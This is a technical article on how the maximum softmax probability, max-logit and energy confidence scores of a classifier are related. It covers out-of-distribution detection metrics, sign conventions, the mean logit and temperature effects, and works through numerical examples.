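# How the energy, max-logit and maximum softmax probability scores are related, and how much the choice matters

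## Three confidence scores computed from the same logits

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into K fixed classes. For each input it computes K numbers called logits, one per class, and picks the class with the largest. Researchers also use the logits to gauge how far to trust that answer, commonly by computing the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit or the energy score. None of these scores requires retraining, so anyone who can see a trained network's logits can compute all three. Their main use is out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs that belong to none of the K classes.

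### Logits, softmax and the option to abstain

The K raw numbers are the logits, f_1 to f_K. A logit can be negative, and the K of them need not add up to anything in particular, so they are not probabilities. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains how the softmax function repairs this. It exponentiates every logit, which makes each one positive, and then divides by the total, which makes them sum to one:

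p_k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

A larger logit always receives a larger probability, so the softmax never changes which class comes first.

A plain classifier gives an answer for every input. A network trained only on animals will label a photograph of a car as an animal, and it may assign that label a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, worried about such silent failures and gave the example of a diagnostic model that is confidently wrong about cases it should pass to a doctor. One remedy is to let the system abstain. In the scheme described by Heng and Soh (2025) in *Know When to Abstain*, the system computes one real-valued score for the input, answers if the score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise declines. What happens after a refusal depends on the application. Hendrycks,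 Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, had in mind a cautious fallback policy or a human who takes over.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) define a confidence score as any continuous-valued function meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions. This definition covers probabilities, such as the maximum softmax probability, and quantities with no natural scale, such as the energy and max-logit scores.

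### Definitions and signs

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), written P, is the largest of the K softmax probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for detecting both misclassified examples and OOD inputs, because they observed that correctly classified examples tend to have a higher MSP than either.

The max-logit score, M, is the largest logit, with no softmax applied. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where several classes look alike and the softmax may split its probability among them. An ordinary photograph of a familiar animal can then get a low P merely because the exact breed is hard to tell.

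The energy score, L, is the natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, or "log-sum-exp" for short:

L = log [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score as a replacement for the maximum softmax probability that needs no change to the network. The name comes from the Gibbs distribution in physics, in which a state with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature. The softmax has this form if class k, with logit f_k, is given the energy −f_k. The softmax denominator then corresponds to the partition function, and minus its logarithm is the free energy of the input.

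Two invented inputs to a three-class network show the scores at work.

| Score | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 5, 4.5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, P | 0.844 | 0.506 |
| Max logit, M | 4 | 5 |
| Energy score, L | 4.170 | 5.680 |

The left-hand input is safer to accept according to P, but the right-hand one is safer according to M and L. The choice of score can affect detection only by changing how inputs are ranked.

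Papers differ on the sign of the energy. Liu and colleagues define the free energy E as the negative log-sum-exp, so familiar inputs have low energy and log P = M + E. They use −E as the score so that higher values mean more familiar inputs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses the same sign but writes the energy as F, and *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) also negates the energy before using it as a score. But in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) call the positive log-sum-exp the "energy", so log P is the max logit minus the energy. The two formulas are equivalent. Below, E follows Liu and colleagues' definition and L = −E, so log P = M − L. In the left-hand column of the table, for example, 4 − 4.170 = −0.170, which is the logarithm of 0.844.

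With these signs, a higher value of P, M or L means more confidence. Some authors negate the scores to measure abnormality. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues used −P and −M as anomaly scores.

Liu and colleagues also allow a temperature T other than 1, dividing each logit by T before taking the exponential and multiplying the logarithm by T afterwards. Unless a temperature appears explicitly, T = 1.

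### Inputs from outside the known classes

An in-distribution (ID) input is of the kind the classifier trained on, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of its classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standardised benchmark for OOD detectors, separates the two by label. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from airplane to truck. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD, but a blurred picture of a dog is not, because "dog" is one of the ten classes.

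OOD inputs vary considerably in difficulty, and the benchmark sorts them into near-OOD and far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show particular objects, but of other kinds. The far group has handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. Zhang and colleagues left out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. For ImageNet-1K, they found no clear way to define distance by meaning, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how hard existing detectors found them. "Near" on ImageNet-1K therefore partly means "difficult for current methods", so worse detector performance on that group is to be expected.

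### Measuring a detector

Detecting OOD inputs with a score requires a threshold. Liu and colleagues choose theirs using only ID data, so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs. This is practical because whoever deploys a classifier has plenty of ID examples but usually cannot know what the OOD inputs will look like.

To compare scores, researchers run them on a test set that mixes ID and OOD inputs. Suppose it holds 20 ID inputs and 4 OOD inputs, and that from lowest score to highest the order is OOD, ID, OOD, ID, OOD, four ID, OOD, and fourteen ID. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, always guessing the common kind looks good when one kind greatly outnumbers the other. A detector that accepted all 24 inputs would be right 83% of the time without detecting any of the OOD inputs.

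**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, which would be 50% if the scores were assigned at random. The example has 20 × 4 = 80 such pairs. The lowest OOD input scores below every ID input, while the other three score above one, two and six ID inputs. So 9 pairs are in the wrong order, and the AUROC is 71/80, or 88.75%.

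**FPR95** uses a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs also accepted. Here that threshold accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs, rejecting only the lowest-scoring one. It also rejects two of the four OOD inputs and accepts the other two, so FPR95 is 50%. Performance looks much worse by this measure than by AUROC.

**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. If ID is the positive class, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts. A common way to compute the area is to lower the threshold past each ID input in turn and average the precision at those points, which gives 97.7% in the example. This result looks better than it is, because a random score would reach about 83%, the proportion of ID inputs in the test set. An AUPR therefore means little without this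 base rate, and Hendrycks and Gimpel report both.

All of these measures depend only on how a score ranks the inputs, not on its numerical level. This matters particularly for P, which can be far too high as a statement of confidence and still rank inputs well. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average P was 91%, yet P still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

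### Changes to a score that leave the detector the same

Many scores that look different are equivalent as detectors because they rank inputs in the same order. Let h be a strictly increasing function, so that a > b always implies h(a) > h(b). If a score s accepts the inputs with s(x) ≥ τ, the score h(s) with the threshold h(τ) accepts exactly the same inputs. Every threshold on one score therefore has a matching threshold on the other with the same true and false positive rates, so FPR95 is the same for both. AUROC is also the same, which *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves by showing that h preserves the order of each ID–OOD pair and every tie, leaving the sum over all pairs unchanged. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) extends the result to the precision-recall curve, and so to AUPR.

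Because the logarithm is strictly increasing, P and log P are *rank-equivalent*, meaning they rank inputs in the same order, and so they give the same detector. For example, accepting inputs with P of at least 0.9 is the same as accepting those with log P of at least log 0.9 ≈ −0.105. For detection, we can therefore replace P with log P = M − L.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) also proves a converse: two scores have equal AUROC for *every* possible pair of ID and OOD distributions only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. P is not a strictly increasing function of either M or L, since it ranks the two invented inputs above in the opposite order. Equal AUROC on one test set does not establish that two scores are interchangeable, because scores that are not rank-equivalent can still tie if their disagreements cancel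 out or involve only pairs of inputs that are both ID or both OOD.

Dividing every logit by a temperature T also divides M by T, so M still ranks the inputs in the same order. Changing T can reorder the inputs under L, and under P when there are three or more classes, which produces a different detector.

Strictness matters in practice because a function that is flat in places turns distinct scores into ties, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. Rounding has this effect on P. In 32-bit arithmetic, any P within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which happens in a two-class problem once the larger logit leads by roughly 17. The required lead is about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit. Inputs with very confident predictions then all share one score, and taking the logarithm of the rounded value cannot restore their order.

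### Which kind of input counts as positive

Researchers disagree about whether ID or OOD inputs are the positives in "true positive" and "false positive". Liu and colleagues treat ID as positive, and the definition of FPR95 above follows them. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early and influential paper in the field, also treats ID as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, citing machine learning convention and the example of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Under their convention, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

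In the 24-input example, catching 95% of the four OOD inputs requires catching all four. The threshold therefore has to be above the highest OOD score, and six of the 20 ID inputs fall below it.

| Measure | ID as positive | OOD as positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| FPR95 | 50% | 30% |
| AUPR | 97.7% | 66.7% |
| AUPR of a random score | about 83% | about 17% |

Swapping which class counts as positive does not change AUROC, because the sign of the score flips too and correctly ordered pairs stay correctly ordered. FPR95 does change, because the two versions use opposite ends of the same curve. One measures how many unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, and the other measures how many familiar inputs it rejects when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The two versions can therefore rank the same two scores differently.

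Recent papers still differ on which errors count as false positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD inputs mistaken for ID, while *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts ID inputs mistaken for OOD. Using an established benchmark doesn't settle the question either, since the original *OpenOOD* (2022) treated ID as the positive class and its successor treats OOD as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, names OOD as the positive class but measures FPR95 at the point where the detector classifies 95% of *ID* data correctly. Anyone comparing FPR95 figures across papers has to check which inputs the 95% refers to.

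## The identity that links the three scores

The maximum softmax probability is a fraction. Its numerator comes from the largest logit, and its denominator is the sum whose logarithm is the energy score. Taking the logarithm of the fraction therefore turns it into a subtraction between the other two scores:

P = exp(M) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

log P = log exp(M) − log [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

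log P = M − L

The first line holds because the largest probability belongs to the largest logit. The second follows from the rule for the logarithm of a quotient, and the third from the definitions of M and L. The identity is exact and holds however the network was trained.

Liu and colleagues reach the same result by first dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(M). log P is then the free energy of the logits with the largest logit subtracted from each. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) repeats the derivation for classifiers that sort user requests by intent.

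Any two of the scores therefore give the third for a particular input. However, the AUROCs of two scores on a test set are not enough to work out how well the third detects OOD inputs.

### The remainder, and a family of scores

Let R be the amount by which the energy score exceeds the max logit. From the identity, R = L − M = −log P. Writing out L and moving M inside the logarithm gives

R = log [1 + Σ exp(f_j − M)],

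where the sum runs over every class except the top one, and the 1 is the top class's own contribution, exp(0). R is always positive, and it depends only on how far the other logits fall below the largest. A single rival level with the top class makes R = log 2 ≈ 0.69, while a single rival 5 units behind makes it 0.007. Distant rivals still add up when there are many of them: with 999 rivals, all 5 units behind, R is 2.05 and P is only 0.13. R also equals the cross-entropy loss, the usual training penalty, that the classifier would incur if its answer were correct.

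The three scores now take a simple form. The max logit is M, the energy score is M + R, and MSP ranks inputs by −R. All three belong to the family

M + aR,

with a = 0 for the max logit and a = 1 for the energy score. MSP is the limit as a tends to minus infinity. To see why, divide the formula by the size of a, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For negative a the result is M/|a| − R, and the first term vanishes as |a| grows.

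The identity can be rearranged as M = L + log P, so if the energy score and MSP both rank one input above another, the max logit does too. The max logit can therefore put a pair in the wrong order only if at least one of the other two scores also fails to order that pair correctly. Where energy and MSP disagree, the max logit may match either ordering.

Shijo and colleagues observed that energy and MSP give opposite signs to the logits below the top one, while the max logit doesn't depend on them. Their formulas show this only loosely, because the term they subtract for MSP still includes the top logit, but derivatives make it exact. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) notes that the derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to any logit is that class's softmax probability. So if the logit of a class below the top one rises slightly, L rises by that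 amount times the class's probability, log P falls by as much as L rises, and M doesn't change. A strong runner-up therefore makes the input look more familiar under energy and less familiar under MSP.

Raising the top logit, by contrast, raises all three scores. M rises by the full increase, L by a fraction P of it, and log P by the remaining fraction, 1 − P. When P is already close to 1, a further rise in the top logit therefore raises L by almost the same amount and hardly changes log P.

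### Three inputs, three different orders

Three invented inputs to a three-class network are enough to make all the rankings differ.

| Input | Logits | M | R | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 8, 7.9, 1 | 8 | 0.645 | 8.645 | 0.525 |
| Familiar and clear | 8.3, 2, 1 | 8.3 | 0.003 | 8.303 | 0.9975 |
| Weak but unrivalled | 5, −3, −3 | 5 | 0.001 | 5.001 | 0.9993 |

The ambiguous input could be a familiar animal of uncertain breed, the kind of case for which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the max logit. The clear input strongly resembles one class and no other. The weak input doesn't produce a large logit for any class, but its largest logit exceeds the others by enough that the softmax gives that class nearly all the probability.

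The max logit ranks the three inputs clear, ambiguous, weak, from highest to lowest. The energy score adds 0.645 to the ambiguous input's max logit and almost nothing to the others, so its order is ambiguous, clear, weak. MSP reverses the energy order, ranking them weak, clear, ambiguous.

Varying a in M + aR shows how far a must move to change each ranking. The ambiguous input overtakes the clear one when a rises above about 0.47, well below the energy score's value of 1. The weak input overtakes the ambiguous one when a falls below about −4.7, but it doesn't overtake the clear one until a reaches about −1,800. The weak and clear inputs differ by 3.3 in M and by less than 0.002 in R. MSP ignores M, so that small difference in R is enough to rank the weak input first.

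The best order depends on which input is OOD. The next table gives the AUROC when one of the three inputs is OOD and the other two are ID.

| The OOD input | MSP | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Familiar and clear | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Weak but unrivalled | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The names in the left-hand column are only an interpretation, since the algebra doesn't imply that a large logit means a familiar input. The middle row also shows that the max logit's AUROC need not fall between those of the other two scores, even though its position is intermediate. If the clear input were the only ID one, the max logit would have an AUROC of 100% and the other two scores would each have 50%.

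### What the softmax discards

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(c), which cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax. P and R are unchanged, while M and L both rise by c. For example, subtracting 4 from the clear input's logits gives 4.3, −2 and −3. Its P is still 0.9975, but its max logit and energy score are now below those of the weak input.

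The softmax loses only one piece of information about the logits, which is any constant added to all of them. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves this from the fact that the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the probabilities determine every difference between logits but not their overall level. *COSMO* (2026) states the result in terms of *centred* logits, which are logits with their mean subtracted. For each set of softmax probabilities, exactly one set of centred logits produces it.

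The softmax therefore retains some information about the size of the logits. It preserves the differences between them, so doubling all the logits generally changes the probabilities. MSP loses most of the information it lacks at a later step, when it keeps only the largest probability.

Adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy score but not its softmax probabilities, so two classifiers can agree on every probability for every input and still have different energy scores. The number added can vary from input to input. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used this freedom in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They trained networks both to classify and to make the log-sum-exp of the logits track how probable the input itself was. Ordinary classifier training doesn't include the second objective.

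The same freedom can also add noise. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. An earlier detector averaged each node's energy score with those of its neighbours, so a node with an extreme score could distort the scores around it. Yang and colleagues pointed out that shifting the logits can make the energy score arbitrarily high or low without changing the classification. They added two training penalties, one on variation in the sum of a node's logits and one on variation in the length of its logit vector. On the Cora citation graph, with OOD nodes made by manipulating the graph's structure, FPR95 fell from 73% to 26%. Because both penalties were used, we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from controlling the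 shift.

### Energy as softmax information plus the mean logit

The identity has a counterpart for every class: log p_j = f_j − L. Averaging it over all K classes, and writing m for the mean logit, gives

mean of log p_j = m − L,

and therefore

L = m − mean of log p_j.

The second term has a familiar meaning. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of 1/K. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from u to p, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is

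KL(u ‖ p) = Σ (1/K) log [(1/K) / p_j] = −log K − mean of log p_j.

Substituting this into the formula for L gives

L = m + log K + KL(u ‖ p).

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) published this relation, with the KL divergence on the left-hand side, in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*. Log K is the same for every input, and the divergence depends only on the softmax probabilities. So the energy score adds only the mean logit to the information in the full set of probabilities.

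This is also true of the max logit, because M − m = log P − mean of log p_j, which depends only on the probabilities. Tian and colleagues used M − m itself as a detection score. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) instead used the size of the gradient of KL(u ‖ p) with respect to the network's parameters. Both scores start from the idea that a classifier's probabilities should be further from uniform on familiar inputs.

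In the three-input example, the mean logit accounts for the whole disagreement.

| Input | m | KL(u ‖ p) | M − m | L − m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 5.63 | 1.91 | 2.37 | 3.01 |
| Familiar and clear | 3.77 | 3.44 | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| Weak but unrivalled | −0.33 | 4.24 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Subtracting each input's mean logit makes the max logit and energy score both rank the weak input first and the ambiguous one last, as MSP does. The "weak" input looked weak only because its mean logit was low.

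### When the mean logit is close to zero

How much the mean logit matters in a real network depends on how much it varies between inputs. If it were the same for every input, it would not affect any ranking, whatever its value. The way classifiers learn gives reason to expect the mean logit to stay small in some networks.

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1 if k is the correct class and p_k otherwise. Since the probabilities sum to one, these derivatives sum to zero. Training therefore pushes the correct logit up and the others down by the same total amount, and the loss does not push all the logits in the same direction.

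To see what this does to the network's parameters, consider its final layer. It computes each logit as f_k = w_k · h + b_k, where h is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the input, w_k is the weight vector for class k, and b_k is a constant called the bias. Averaging over the classes gives

m = w̄ · h + b̄,

where w̄ and b̄ are the average weight vector and the average bias. The gradient for each w_k is the derivative for its logit multiplied by h, so these gradients also sum to zero. Plain gradient descent then leaves w̄ exactly where the random initialisation put it. An average of K independent random vectors centred on zero is typically smaller than a single one by a factor of √K, or about 32 for a thousand classes. The mean logit can still change during training, because the features h change.

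Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at each training step, shrinks this leftover average. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) showed that the sum of the final-layer weights over the classes stays constant without weight decay and falls exponentially with it, at a rate that depends on the decay setting and not on the data. They trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, and the measured sums closely followed the predicted curves.

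But the shrinkage can be slow. By Kunin and colleagues' formula, a weight decay of 0.0001 would remove only about a third of the initial sum over 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images. A weight decay of 0.005 would remove practically all of it. These figures are for batches of 256, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum.

The argument also depends on the optimiser. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) studied language models, whose final layer has the same form but with one weight vector for each of about 50,000 word pieces. They proved that gradient descent keeps the average vector fixed but that Adam, the usual optimiser for such models, generally does not. Adam rescales each gradient by the size of its own past values, so gradients that sum to zero before the rescaling may not afterwards. In their smaller experiments,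 the length of the average vector reached 63% to 82% of the average length of the individual vectors. With a version of Adam that used the same rescaling for every word piece, it was 1% to 3%.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk traced the drift to very unequal word frequencies. An image classifier with equally common classes may therefore drift less, though their experiments didn't test this.

*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) measured the mean logit in language models with 16 million to 221 million parameters. The mean logit diverged at high learning rates, and weight decay reduced the divergence only slightly. Subtracting the average output vector from every output vector after each training step kept the mean logit at zero without changing the probabilities or the loss. The same subtraction would work on a trained image classifier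 if the average bias were also subtracted from every bias. Recomputing the energy score afterwards would show how much of its performance came from the mean logit.

Another remedy in their comparison, z-loss, adds a penalty proportional to L², the square of the log-sum-exp, which pulls the energy score towards zero. If L were zero for every input, the energy score could not distinguish between inputs, and M would equal log P. In practice the penalty is mild and applies only to training inputs.

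### Two classes

For a classifier with two classes, centring the logits removes all disagreement between the scores. Let g be the logit gap, the largest logit minus the second largest. Two centred logits with a gap of g must be g/2 and −g/2, so g determines everything else:

M = g/2

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−g)]

L = log [exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2)]

M clearly increases with g. So does P, because exp(−g) shrinks as g grows. The derivative of L with respect to g is

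½ × [exp(g/2) − exp(−g/2)] / [exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2)],

which is positive whenever g is above zero. All three scores are therefore strictly increasing functions of the gap, which makes them rank-equivalent.

If the logits are not centred, M and L each gain the mean logit m, while P stays the same. In a two-class network, any disagreement between MSP and the other two scores must therefore come from differences in m between inputs. The gradients for the two weight vectors are exact opposites, so Adam rescales them equally and, weight decay aside, the sum of the vectors stays fixed during training. With many classes, Adam can change that sum. But even with two classes, m can still vary with the features, because the average of only two random initial weight vectors is not especially small.

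The result doesn't extend to three classes. The logits 4, 4 and −8 have a mean of zero, and so do 3, −1 and −2. The first set has the higher max logit, 4 against 3, and the higher energy score, 4.69 against 3.02, but its P is lower, 0.50 against 0.98. With three or more classes, the gap to the runner-up no longer determines all the logits, so the scores can rank inputs differently even when the mean logit is zero for every input.

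## When energy and max logit nearly coincide

The energy score is the max logit plus the remainder R. The two scores are therefore close in value when R is small, and they rank inputs similarly when R varies little between inputs. The maximum value of R depends on the number of classes and on how far the top logit is above the others. Derivations with no named source are the author's own.

### Bounds on the remainder

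In the formula R = log [1 + Σ exp(f_j − M)], the sum runs over the K − 1 classes below the top one. No logit exceeds M, so each term of the sum is positive and at most 1, and the whole sum is at most K − 1. Hence

0 < R ≤ log K.

*Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) gives essentially the same bounds. R equals log K when all the logits are equal, and it approaches 0 as the gap between the top logit and every other logit grows. Log K is 2.30 for 10 classes and 6.91 for 1,000.

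The logit gap g, which is the top logit's lead over the runner-up, gives tighter bounds. The runner-up contributes exp(−g) to the sum, and each remaining class contributes something between 0 and exp(−g). Therefore

log [1 + exp(−g)] ≤ R ≤ log [1 + (K − 1) exp(−g)].

R is close to the lower bound when only one rival class contributes much to it, and it equals the upper bound when all the rival classes have the same logit. With two classes, the bounds are the same.

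| Logit gap, g | Lower bound, any K | Upper bound, 10 classes | Upper bound, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 4.91 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.059 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0004 | 0.044 |

A gap of 5 makes energy and max logit nearly equal in a ten-class network, but with 1,000 classes they can still differ by 2. The gap must be well above log K to guarantee that the top logit dominates the sum, whatever the other logits are. At g = log(K − 1), the upper bound on R is still log 2, or 0.69. To guarantee that R is at most 0.01, the gap must be about log(K − 1) + 4.6, which is 6.8 for 10 classes and 11.5 for 1,000.

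The upper bound is a worst case, but the contributions of low-ranked classes do add up in real networks. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) gives an example from EfficientNet-B3, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The classes ranked 100th and lower together added about twice as much to the softmax denominator as the second-ranked class did.

If P is known, R can be computed without the gap, because R = −log P. When P is at least 0.99, R is at most about 0.010, however many classes there are. Liu and colleagues illustrate the energy score with two such inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. A CIFAR-10 image had a P of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, and a picture of a house number had a P of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11. By the identity, their max logits were about 11.2 and 7.1, so the max logit separates the two images about as widely as the energy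 score does.

### When the two scores order a pair differently

Suppose that input x has a higher max logit than input y. The difference between their energy scores is

L(x) − L(y) = [M(x) − M(y)] − [R(y) − R(x)].

The energy score puts y first only if this difference is negative, which requires

R(y) − R(x) > M(x) − M(y).

So y must have the larger remainder R, by more than its deficit in M. A larger remainder means a lower P, so whenever the two scores disagree, the energy score ranks the input with the less certain prediction higher. In the previous section's invented example, the clear input's max logit was 0.3 higher than the ambiguous input's, but its R was 0.64 lower, so the energy score ranked the ambiguous input higher.

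Every remainder R lies between 0 and log K, so any two remainders differ by less than log K. Energy and max logit therefore rank two inputs in the same order whenever their max logits differ by log K or more. log K is 2.30 for 10 classes and 6.91 for 1,000. Whether that is large depends on how widely the network's logits vary. Blanchard and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits whose logits ranged from about −19 to 20, so 2.30 was a small part of the range.

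The condition is much stricter when both inputs have a high P. If both have a P of at least 0.9, their remainders differ by at most 0.105, so the scores can disagree only if the max logits differ by less than that. If both have a P of at least 0.99, the limit is 0.010. These limits do not depend on K, so with 1,000 classes the scores can disagree across a larger gap in max logits only when at least one input has a low P.

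A large remainder does not by itself make the two scores disagree. If R were 2 for every input, the energy score would be 2 units above the max logit, and both would rank the inputs identically.

### Why small differences can still change AUROC

AUROC depends on how often ID inputs score higher than OOD inputs, not on the margin between their scores. A tiny remainder can therefore change AUROC a lot if the max logits differ by even less. Suppose every ID input has a max logit of 10.00 and a P of 0.999, while every OOD input has a max logit of 9.99 and a P of 0.98. The max logit has an AUROC of 100%. Adding the remainders changes each score by at most about 0.02, but the resulting energy scores are 10.001 for the ID inputs and 10.010 for the OOD inputs, so the energy score has an AUROC of 0%.

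Real max logits are more spread out than this. The AUROCs of the two scores can differ by no more than the share of ID–OOD pairs that the scores order differently. If R is at most 0.02 for every input, the scores can order a pair differently only when its max logits are within 0.02 of each other. If the max logits of both groups are spread evenly over the same 10-unit range, only about 0.4% of pairs are that close, so the AUROCs differ by at most about 0.4 percentage points. The actual difference is likely to be smaller, because some reversals raise the AUROC and others lower it.

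FPR95 can be more sensitive, since it depends on a single threshold and many OOD inputs may have scores near it. Shijo and colleagues tested both scores on three 1,000-class ImageNet classifiers. The FPR95 of energy and max logit differed by 0.7 percentage points on a Swin Transformer, 2.1 on MobileNetV3 and 5.8 on ResNet-50d. Max logit did better on the Swin Transformer and ResNet-50d. With this many classes, the two scores may not be interchangeable.

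### What temperature does to the energy score

With a temperature T, the energy score becomes

L_T = T log Σ exp(f_j / T),

where the sum now includes every class. Moving the max logit outside the logarithm gives

L_T = M + T log [1 + Σ exp((f_j − M) / T)],

with the sum again over the classes below the top one. The logarithm lies between 0 and log K, as before, so L_T exceeds M by at most T log K. As T falls to 0, this excess vanishes and the energy score becomes the max logit. With 1,000 classes and T = 0.1, for example, the two are at most 0.69 apart.

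When T is very large, every f_j / T is close to zero, and exp(f_j / T) is approximately 1 + f_j / T. The sum over all K classes is then about K(1 + m/T), where m is the mean logit. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by T gives

L_T ≈ T log K + m.

The first term is the same for every input, so at a very high temperature, the energy score ranks inputs by their mean logit. If the mean logit is also the same for every input, the ranking depends on the next term in the approximation, which is the variance of the input's logits divided by 2T.

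Between these extremes, the derivative of L_T with respect to T is the entropy of the softmax probabilities at that temperature, −Σ p_j log p_j. Entropy is near 0 when one class has almost all the probability and log K when all classes are equally probable. Raising T therefore raises the energy scores of uncertain inputs the most. If OOD inputs tend to be more uncertain, a higher temperature moves them up the ranking.

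Liu and colleagues tested temperatures from 1 to 1,000 on a WideResNet, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. FPR95 rose as T increased, and they recommended leaving T at 1. They argue that a larger T makes the predictions more uniform and the energy scores harder to tell apart. But bringing scores closer together can't change FPR95 unless it also changes their order. The limit above suggests more specifically that FPR95 rose because the score loses the information in the max logit at high temperatures and keeps only the mean logit, which may be a poor detector. They did not test temperatures below 1, so their results don't show whether moving towards the max logit would have helped.

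### What temperature does to MSP

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which also used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, reported the opposite effect for MSP. Detection improved as the temperature T rose, but changed little above about T = 100. The two findings are compatible because the scores have different limits as T increases.

| Score | Ranking as T falls to 0 | Ranking as T grows |
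|---|---|---|
| Energy | Max logit, M | Mean logit, m |
| MSP | Logit gap, g | Max logit minus mean logit, M − m |

Write P_T for the MSP at temperature T. Its reciprocal is

1/P_T = 1 + Σ exp(−(M − f_j) / T),

with the sum over the classes below the top one. As T falls, all the terms shrink, but the runner-up's term shrinks most slowly and comes to dominate. Cattelan and Silva show that P_T is then approximately 1 / [1 + exp(−g/T)], which increases with the gap. The other rivals still have some influence at any temperature above zero. Together they can increase the runner-up's contribution by a factor of at most K − 1, which has the same effect as reducing the gap by T log(K − 1). With 1,000 classes and T = 0.1, that reduction is at most 0.69, so P_T always puts the input with the larger gap first if the gaps differ by more than 0.69.

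For large T, the same approximation as before gives

1/P_T ≈ K − K(M − m) / T.

A larger M − m makes the right-hand side smaller and P_T larger, so softmax at a very high temperature ranks inputs by M − m. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* proves an equivalent result using the average difference between the top logit and the others, which equals (M − m) × K/(K − 1).

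The paper also explains why raising the softmax temperature might help. At a high but finite temperature, P_T increases with the average difference between the top logit and the others, but decreases with the average squared difference. The squared differences are large when some logits are close to the top one and others are far below it. For example, a photograph of a dog produced a "cat" logit close to the "dog" logit but much lower logits for cars and trucks. ID images tended to have larger squared differences than OOD images with the same average difference, so the squared term lowered their scores more than those of OOD images. This effect shrinks as T rises, which also explains why raising T further eventually makes little difference.

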